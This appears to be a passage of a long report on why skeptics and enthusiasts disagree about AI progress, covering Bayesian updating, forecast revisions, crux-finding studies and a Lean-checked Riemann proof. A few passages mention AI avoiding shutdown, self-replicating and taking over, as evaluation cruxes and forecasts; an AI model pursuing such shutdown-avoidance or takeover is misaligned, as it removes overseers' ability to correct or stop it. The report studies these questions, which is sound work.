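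Readers who knew their own habits could correct for them, but Dorst thinks people rarely do. He presents the model as unfinished work, and nobody has tested whether it describes people who argue about AI. The model does suggest one advantage of benchmarks over anecdotes, which is that a benchmark applies the same scoring rule to every answer and so counts answers without errors as carefully as those with them.

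### What equal access would change

Equal access would probably do most to narrow the dispute over what current systems can do, because some of that dispute comes from people describing different products and different jobs. If the philosopher spent a week with the programmer's agents and the programmer read the philosophy the model writes, they would disagree much less.

Early access to new models can't explain a disagreement that has lasted for years, however. Most models reach the public within weeks or months of reaching the companies' staff. If this delay were the only difference, skeptics today would believe roughly what insiders believed a few months ago, and they don't. But outsiders may never see data about how the companies do their research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished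 evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

Access to such data seems to have changed minds at METR about the pace of AI progress. METR's resulting range, from 1.3 to 3, is still wide enough for a moderate skeptic and a strong enthusiast to keep disagreeing. Publishing the data would help people who distrust METR, but they would still have to interpret figures that puzzled the people who produced them.

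Equal access to evidence would probably do little to resolve disagreements about generality and economic impact. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which skeptics about generality already expect AI to do well. An economist who expects weak links to hold back growth could accept that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed and barely change a growth forecast. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament had the same public evidence and each other's arguments, but their estimates of explosive growth still differed by about a factor of ten.

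## Motives, group loyalty and whether people in this dispute update rationally

The explanations so far assume that skeptics and enthusiasts want to get the answer right and reason fairly well about what they see. People in the dispute often believe the opposite about each other. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, dismisses warnings that AI will wipe people out and adds that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". Many skeptics make the same charge against companies that promise superintelligence. If the charges are right, the people accused did not reach their stated views through the reasoning that a Bayesian account describes.

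### A model that can fit any change of belief

More generally, critics of Bayesian explanations complain that anyone free to choose a person's prior and background assumptions can justify any belief. Suppose a skeptic gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI is greatly speeding up AI research, then drops to 15% after METR reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. A defender of such explanations can justify even this seemingly perverse drop by supposing that the skeptic thought such a report 50% likely if the claim was true and 70% likely if it was false, perhaps from a suspicion that evaluators exaggerate most when they have little to report. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which is what the drop requires. A rise to 60% would require a ratio of 6, which different assumptions could supply. Some ratio can account for any move between two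 probabilities that are neither zero nor 100%.

Showing that a pattern of belief could be rational does not show that it is. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the pattern in the death-penalty experiment could be rational. In their study of invented diseases, they tried to go further by setting the relevant assumptions before participants saw any test results. The AI debate has almost nothing comparable. To check the excuse given above for the skeptic, someone would have had to ask, before METR's report came out, how likely a finding of a large speed-up was in each case.

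### Motives on both sides

The main rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people demand less evidence for conclusions they want to be true. Money is the obvious motive, since staff at AI companies often own shares in them and executives need investors to expect rapid progress. Careers matter too. A safety researcher's work seems more important if powerful AI is close, and a scholar who has spent decades on another approach to AI has reason to hope that LLMs fail. Group loyalty can bias people even without personal gain, because agreeing with friends and colleagues is pleasant and disagreeing with them can have unpleasant consequences.

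These motives can lead people to either overstate or understate what AI can do. A company has reason to make bold claims about its models to attract investment, but also to make modest ones to avoid regulation. An illustrator might dismiss AI because she wants it to fail, or overrate it because she fears for her income. A critic who already knows what someone believes can nearly always find a motive for it, so this explanation can be made to fit almost any belief, which is the same fault that critics find in the Bayesian one.

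Motives explain the disagreement better when they predict who will be wrong and in which direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. If money were the main source of error, company leaders should have been far too optimistic and people with no stake should have been close to the truth. By Todd's account, the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have worked pretty well. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, expecting much slower progress than actually occurred.

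Todd has a reputation at stake as well. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for hype, so the verdict that he was too cautious suits him. His scores also cover only a single period of fast progress. Leaders who always promise quick results will score well in such a period, whatever their motives, and badly in a slow one.

### Checking unwelcome results more closely

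People tend to examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, as the students in the 1979 death-penalty experiment may have done. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that this habit can be reasonable, even though it looks like motivated reasoning. Nobody has time to check everything, and scientists also spend more effort on results that conflict with their theory than on results that fit it. The extra effort turns up other explanations for the unwelcome result. How strongly a result supports a claim depends on which other explanations a person knows about, so someone who has found several has better grounds for doubt.

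Kelly's argument covers the flaws a person finds, but not the trust they place in results they barely checked. Suppose half of all AI studies have a serious flaw, which a careful reading catches 80% of the time and a quick one 20% of the time. A skeptic reads an impressive result carefully and finds that the answers had leaked, then skims a study in which a model failed and notices nothing wrong. The second study still has a 44% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 17% if the skeptic had read it carefully and found nothing. The skeptic would therefore be wrong to treat the second study as sound, even though the flaw they found in the first was real.

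### A test that a person can fail

Probability theory supplies a test that doesn't depend on anyone's prior or background assumptions. A person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible results,

P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(H | E₂) + ...

The reason is simple. Someone who expects that better information will make them more confident already has grounds to be more confident.

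A person might give a claim a 10% chance and see a one-in-five chance that next year's evidence will move them to 40%. That outcome contributes 0.2 × 40, or 8 points, to the average of their possible future estimates, which must equal 10%. The other outcomes have a combined chance of four in five and must contribute the remaining 2 points, so they must lower the estimate to 2.5% on average. A skeptic who says "I'm at 10%, I might well go to 40%, and otherwise I'll stay where I am" fails the test, whatever their reasons for starting at 10%.

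In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith derives a limit that people find easier to apply. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a person at 10% gave a 60% chance to ending up at 20% or higher, those outcomes alone would add at least 12 points to the average of their possible future probabilities, which has to be 10%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's probability of explosive growth was ten times the median superforecaster's, so that superforecaster should have thought it at most 10% likely that they would ever reach the expert's figure.

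A person can pass this test and still be badly wrong. For example, someone who thinks there is no chance of AGI and never expects to change their mind would pass.

### Dorst's defense of predictable drift

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that most people fail the test and that failing it can be rational. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Philosophers were arguing over whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of facts about the world. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction, while most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction if he chose Oxford, even though his choice of university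 was not evidence about it. Someone choosing today between a job at an AI company and one in an economics department could make a similar prediction about their future view of AI's economic impact.

Dorst points out that earlier Bayesian models of polarization don't cover cases where people can predict their own polarization. In the models of Jern and colleagues or Henderson and Gebharter, only an onlooker who knows more than the two people involved can predict that they will move apart. For all the two people know, the result will bring them closer.

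In his model, Dorst drops the assumption that rational people always know what their evidence supports. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which a person sees some letters with gaps and judges whether an English word fits. Someone who finds a word should be certain that one exists. Someone who finds nothing may have missed one, so Dorst thinks they should stay near 50% confident that there is a word.

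Suppose there are 100 puzzles, each with a 50% chance of having a solution, and the person finds half of the solutions that exist. They typically find 25 solutions and give each of the other 75 puzzles a 45% chance of having one. They now expect about 59 of the 100 to have solutions, and they are about 97% sure that more than half do. Before starting, they would have given that a 46% chance, and they could have predicted the increase. Yet each search made them more accurate on average, and the mean squared error of their probabilities fell from 0.25 to about 0.18.

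Looking for flaws in a study resembles this puzzle. A skeptic who finds leaked test answers has clear evidence of a flaw, but one who finds nothing is left wondering what they missed. After checking many impressive results this way, a skeptic could gradually conclude that most are flawed. An enthusiast who checks many failures for poor elicitation could likewise come to blame it for most of them. Dorst offers a similar account of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes, and reports an experiment that supports the claim that such searches polarize people.

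The main objection is that a person who expects the drift can correct for it. Anyone who knows they find half the solutions should drop to one-third after an unsuccessful search, not 45%. The average of their later beliefs is then 50% again, and their squared error falls a little further, to 0.17. Dorst's defense depends on people not knowing how much an unsuccessful search should lower their confidence. That is plausible on the first puzzle but much less so after a hundred, if someone has shown them the answers. People who follow AI get answers, because new scores come out and forecasts reach their deadlines. The defense therefore works better for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model really understands, than for questions about next year's models.

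Dorst has another reason to want a rational explanation. His own political views were as predictable as his friends', and he thinks a person can't coherently hold a belief while calling it irrational. But someone in his position could instead hold the belief less firmly.

### Surprised by something one expected

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about a failure he found in himself. He had followed the research on LLMs and expected them to improve quickly, but he was still surprised when he first used the models of 2023. That April he read a paper in which 25 AI agents, placed in an environment like the computer game *The Sims*, held a Valentine's Day party. He noticed himself becoming more inclined to believe that humans live in a computer simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming and he had not doubted it.

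An event that someone fully expects can't justify much change in their beliefs. If a person gives a claim a 10% chance and some event a 95% chance, the event can raise the claim's probability to at most about 10.5%, which is 10% divided by 0.95. Carlsmith compares his own mistake to that of a person who has always known they will die but takes it in only when a doctor shows them the scans. He recommends imagining the AI systems one expects in a few years and asking what one will believe on seeing them. Carlsmith was writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the advice works equally well for beliefs about capabilities. It also applies to enthusiasts if they expect an occasional disappointing model but lose confidence each time one appears.

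Some predictable changes in belief are legitimate, because an unlikely large fall can balance a likely small rise. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a company will build AGI by a certain date, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate of the risk is 8%. They should be 80% confident that they will become more worried, because their estimate will rise to 10% if AGI arrives. If the date passes without AGI, their estimate will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%.

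### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

Published forecasts are the best record of people changing their minds about the pace of AI. Well-known forecasters who have given several dates for AGI mostly brought them forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025, and brought them forward again in early 2026. Only this broad pattern is reliable, because there were exceptions (Besiroglu pushed the date back in the first period) and forecasters define AGI differently.

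In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their forecast dates later over the course of 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how a person could reasonably become less bullish while AI was speeding up. He had thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, but this was still much slower than the fastest progress he had considered possible.

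In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors had moved their date for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s. This exaggerated the change, because 2027 had been only their single most likely year, and they had given the later years combined a higher probability. The article quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the revision as an admission of defeat and reminded readers that he had called the scenario a work of fiction. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

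Forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) made a much larger change. They now think that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Later in November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

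METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

These revisions are hard to score on the expected-belief test because most published figures are median dates, and the test applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date. Where probabilities are available, the changes are not too large to pass, since a person at 50% can consistently see up to a 62.5% chance of one day reaching 80%. The forecasters would have failed the test if they had expected METR's finding and still waited for it before revising, but the 4% suggests that they did not expect it. Their model was badly wrong, but it could still have been coherent.

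Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many of the November revisions were overdue. The companies had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. He is right about anyone who expected METR to find a large speed-up. Someone who in October gave that finding a 70% chance, and knew it would raise their probability of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 to 60%, should already have been at 42% or higher. Mowshowitz puts the probability of such researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

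### Why a run of moves in one direction proves little

People can keep revising in the same direction without resisting the evidence. The skeptic in this report's first worked example followed Bayes' rule throughout and moved up after each of four passed tests, from 10% to 90%. Before the tests, that skeptic would have put the chance of four passes in a row at only 1.4%. The run suggests that 10% was too low a starting point, though a rational person can start from a mistaken belief.

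Even someone who updates rationally will usually move their forecast for AGI later as time passes. Suppose they think that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. At the start of 2026, they should give it a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If a year passes without AGI, that probability falls to 59% and their median date moves a year later. They should expect this to happen with 80% probability. In the other 20% of cases, AGI arrives and their probability rises to 100%, so the average across both outcomes is still 67%. This effect may explain part of the shift toward later dates in 2025.

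Forecasters also react to the same news, so when METR's report moved a dozen people in the same week, it was closer to one observation than to twelve. Stated probabilities are noisy too. A commenter on a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared his views with the authors', then retracted the comparison after thinking more carefully and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

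Reversing direction doesn't show that someone is irrational either. The expected-belief rule limits how much a person should expect to move in total. If they start at p, the squares of all their future changes should add up, on average, to no more than p × (1 − p). For someone who went from 40% to 25% in 2025 and up to 50% in 2026, the squares add up to 0.085, while the limit on the average is 0.24.

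Repeated misses on separate questions, after a person has noticed the pattern, are better evidence of a fault. Cotra's case comes close. Her January 2026 forecast of time horizons soon looked much too low to her, although she had already set it above the long-run trend to allow for recent acceleration. The title of her post includes the word "again". But time horizons are a single trend, and forecasters have not missed in the same way on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench as the exception, with a median forecast 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores there because these might attract scrutiny, so their mistake was about the companies' motives rather than the models.

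### Who changed their minds and why

The 2025 revisions are hard to explain if motives alone drive the dispute, because a loyal advocate would have had good reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo and Lifland were famous for forecasting an early date, and they published later ones knowing that critics would use them. Marcus did use them, and he reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, felt misled.

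In November 2026, most of the prominent changes of view were toward expecting faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had seen only the public version of its report. These people had heard the companies' claims for months, but METR, an outside evaluator, moved them further than the companies had. Differences in trust would explain this better than motives would, since the conclusion was equally welcome or unwelcome from either source. Mowshowitz still found many skeptics after the report.

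Some people change their minds without any new result. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes how he went from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He used to reason that machines had taken over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment, so there would be work for him after AGI too. Then he considered the politics. Workers can now resist a government by refusing to work, but if AI did all the work, the state would no longer need them. He already knew every fact in this argument but had not put them together. Standard Bayesian models assume that people have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, so they can't represent a change like Borretti's or fully explain why a good argument sometimes persuades someone whom years of test scores have not.

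## Which evidence could settle the dispute

Years of test scores have changed few minds, partly because hardly anyone says in advance how a score would change their opinion. Afterward, skeptics and enthusiasts can both decide that the score was about as likely whichever side is right, and keep their opinions. A result can settle a question only if both sides say beforehand that it would move them in the same direction, and far enough that they would nearly agree.

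In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues imagine a question that meets this standard. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. They will agree almost completely about extinction risk in 2030, whether or not the growth happens.

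### Why a test can inform both sides without bringing them closer

Few real questions are as easy to settle as this hypothetical one. A skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has general ability, and an enthusiast thinks the chance is 80%. They agree that the model is as likely to pass a new test as to fail it, and they say beforehand how they would respond to each result.

| | Skeptic | Enthusiast | Gap (percentage points) |
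|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| If the model passes | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| If the model fails | 5% | 65% | 60 |

Both people learn something from either result, and both move the same way, but they stay 60 points apart.

Two people should expect a test to bring them closer only if they predict different results. This is because a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. If two people agree on how likely each result is, and no result would make the less confident person the more confident one, the average gap between them after the test must equal the gap they have now. One result can narrow the gap only if another would widen it. Alice and Bob agreed about what explosive growth would mean but disagreed about whether it was coming. Ana and Ben, however, could predict every future score alike and still disagree about what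 the scores showed.

### An eight-week search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question in dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for cruxes about the danger from AI, and it released its report in March 2024. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration as a way for researchers with clashing theories to jointly design studies that test their competing predictions. The institute's participants took a similar approach, though they made forecasts instead of running experiments.

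The larger question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Half of the participants were skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The other half, the concerned group, included AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

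The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% and 88%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

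Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarize most of the other's case accurately. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

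### How much a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured what a crux is worth to one person by how much the answer should improve that person's forecast. If q is the person's probability of a catastrophe now and p is their probability after learning the answer, the improvement is

D = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The value of information is the average of D over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. No crux can have a higher value than learning whether the catastrophe will happen, so that value is the maximum.

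Suppose someone puts the probability of the disputed outcome at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. That crux would be worth about 5% of the maximum, roughly the same as the median concerned participant's best crux. The median skeptic's best crux was worth 9.5%.

Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For the skeptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would cut the median concerned estimate to 2% and leave the median skeptic's at 0.1%. Six questions had no value to the median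 person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer to a question. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair on this question, a skeptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael.

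| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's odds gives the finding a 22.2% chance. Their expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, this closes about 5% of the gap.

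All of the narrowing comes from Blake and Yael's different forecasts of what METR will find. If their forecasts had matched, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. The gap would narrow if METR found nothing, because that would reassure Yael, and widen if METR did make the finding, because that would alarm Yael and barely affect Blake.

Some questions should widen the gap between two people even though they are very informative to one of them. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the safety researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at one in a billion, would not move in either case. Riley sees a 20% chance that the researchers will halve their estimates, and Claire sees a 1% chance. Averaging their odds gives about 5%, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

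Different forecasts don't help settle the dispute if people disagree about what the result would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Yet learning the answer should widen the gap between the median pair of a concerned participant and a skeptic. One concerned participant would become less worried after such a year, because humanity would have lived through it with very advanced AI.

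### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Only part of the evidence about 2100 can appear before 2030. The skeptics' initial probabilities were also so low that they could not coherently expect to raise them much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

The participants may also have pictured different events. A person who thinks AI is dangerous might imagine a model that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the definition. One skeptic pointed out that the abilities in the METR question might be present "only barely". Defining the events in more detail would reduce this problem.

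The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a further reason, that if one answer could bring two people's views together, they would probably disagree less already. This need not be true, since a single answer would bring Alice's and Bob's views together even though they start 39 points apart. But Alice and Bob disagree widely about what will happen by 2030, whereas the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI's near future.

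At least one of the 2023 cruxes now seems to have an answer. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about whole numbers), one of David Hilbert's 1900 problems, or a Millennium Prize problem. AI would count as responsible if an expert panel judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet these terms, although the panel does not seem to have ruled. The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the skeptics, who were less worried about AI, came closer on its mathematical progress.

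The answer should not have changed either group's view much. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a solution and 0.10% without one. The concerned group's medians were 20% with a solution and about 24% without one, so a solution should have left that group slightly less worried. These figures are rough because most participants spent no more than ten minutes on this forecast.

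Most of the other questions stay open until 2030. Paul Christiano, one of the five safety researchers, seems to have become more worried since 2023, which makes it less likely that three of the five will halve their estimates.

### METR's 2025 pilot

A narrower question produced a better crux. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. They measured progress by "effective compute", the extra computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model's abilities with older methods. The speed would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much within any two years before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

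The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked what they would forecast if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement.

That is true only if AI succeeds at the projects. Suppose a typical member of each group gives success a 25% chance. If AI fails, the superforecaster's estimate should fall to about 4.7% and the expert's to about 19.8%, which widens the gap to about 15 points. The average gap over both outcomes is still 12 points. The month-long projects are a useful crux because success would persuade superforecasters, but failure would barely change the experts' estimates.

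Neither the pilot's experts nor its superforecasters would have learned much from AI outscoring a person on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would have considered a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would have remained much more doubtful.

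The superforecasters and experts in the pilot still disagreed about AI's effects on society. METR asked them about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they imagined AI progress speeding up threefold or tenfold, but they remained far apart. The pilot was small, and some participants seem to have interpreted the terms differently, but it suggests that a result could settle much of a dispute about the pace of AI progress while leaving the dispute about its impact almost unchanged.

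### What each kind of evidence rules out

A result is more likely to settle something if it leaves the losing side few auxiliary hypotheses to blame.

| Evidence | Excuses it removes | Excuses it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | The model had seen the answers | Poor elicitation; problems unlike real work |
| Randomized trials | Users misjudged how much AI helped; people gave AI the tasks that suited it | Old tools; unusual participants |
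| Forecasts and bets with fixed terms | One side changed its standard afterward | Badly chosen terms; disagreement about what the result means |
| Economic data | The test was unlike real work | Other causes of growth; slow adoption |
| Computer-checked proofs | A careless or dishonest author; a mistake in a long argument | Human help; mathematics is a special case |

Unpublished problems stay secret only if whoever keeps them is trustworthy. A company's model usually runs on the company's own computers, so testing it even once may reveal the questions to the company. Writing new problems for each test is safest, but it is expensive and makes scores hard to compare over time.

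Randomized trials lose their advantage if people refuse to be randomized, as many programmers did in METR's second coding trial. More programmers might agree to a trial that compared the newest tools with year-old ones, because nobody would have to work without AI. Such a trial would directly measure how much the tools had improved, but not how much they help compared with working without AI.

Bets make people commit to terms and give them a reason to be honest. If a skeptic gives a claim a 2.5% chance and an enthusiast gives it 25%, they can find odds that appeal to both. Suppose the enthusiast stakes $10 against the skeptic's $90. The enthusiast expects to gain $15 (0.25 × $90 − 0.75 × $10), and the skeptic expects to gain $7.50 (0.975 × $10 − 0.025 × $90).

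A bet can still fail to capture the real disagreement. Two people who expect growth of 3% and 12% disagree greatly about AI's impact, but both would take Moll and Imas's side in their bet against 15% growth. Bets also understate some people's confidence, because someone who thinks AI will soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, has little use for money that arrives afterward.

Economic data measure what people actually produce, which addresses the complaint that benchmarks are unlike real work. However, the data arrive late, and a single year of high growth could have many causes. Computer-checked proofs, by contrast, can settle within days whether a result is correct, but they show only part of what people want to know about the AI that helped to find it.

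### From a warning about hype to the Riemann proof

Mathematicians had argued about AI's abilities for months before the Riemann proof. On June 2, 2026, a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. More than 150 professors backed it, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), and it warned governments in particular not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The group feared that AI would produce plausible but incorrect proofs that were hard to check, and that researchers would lose credit for work the systems relied on.

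In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the declaration, which was not simply a denial of AI's abilities. He writes that both optimists and pessimists worried that company publicity was distorting people's idea of the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration complaining of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed within about a week. In one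 of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well", because mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. They already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He published no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

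A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis met the standard for decisive evidence unusually well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that eight days before the proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the core of Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran checks that correspond to these questions and certified the proof the day after it appeared.

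Such checks can outweigh even a very low prior. Suppose one announced proof in a thousand is correct, and a false one has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving all four checks. A proof that survives then has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor, whoever wrote it. Even so, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed refutation that many people helped to spread. A test can settle a question only for people who accept its terms.

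### What people can still dispute about the proof

Marcus (2026), a leading skeptic about AI's generality, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He therefore accepted the proof within two days, then disputed how much of it was AI's work and whether the achievement would carry over to other fields.

Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who knows AI well, and he guided Claude for months. According to Singal, Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. Both accounts could be right if Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did most of the work that followed.

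The Lean code can't show who had which idea, but other evidence could. Anthropic could release the records of the collaboration, and number theorists could pick out the key ideas without knowing whether Alpöge or Claude proposed them. Other mathematicians could try the same model on problems of similar difficulty. Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. AI evidently needs little guidance to prove some new results, though this doesn't show how much it needed here.

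Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. That may have been premature, since two mathematicians were already discussing in *Scientific American* what its new ideas could make possible in number theory. Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

On whether the result transfers to other fields, Marcus points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it, and their answers are much harder to verify. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue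 could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for work outside mathematics.

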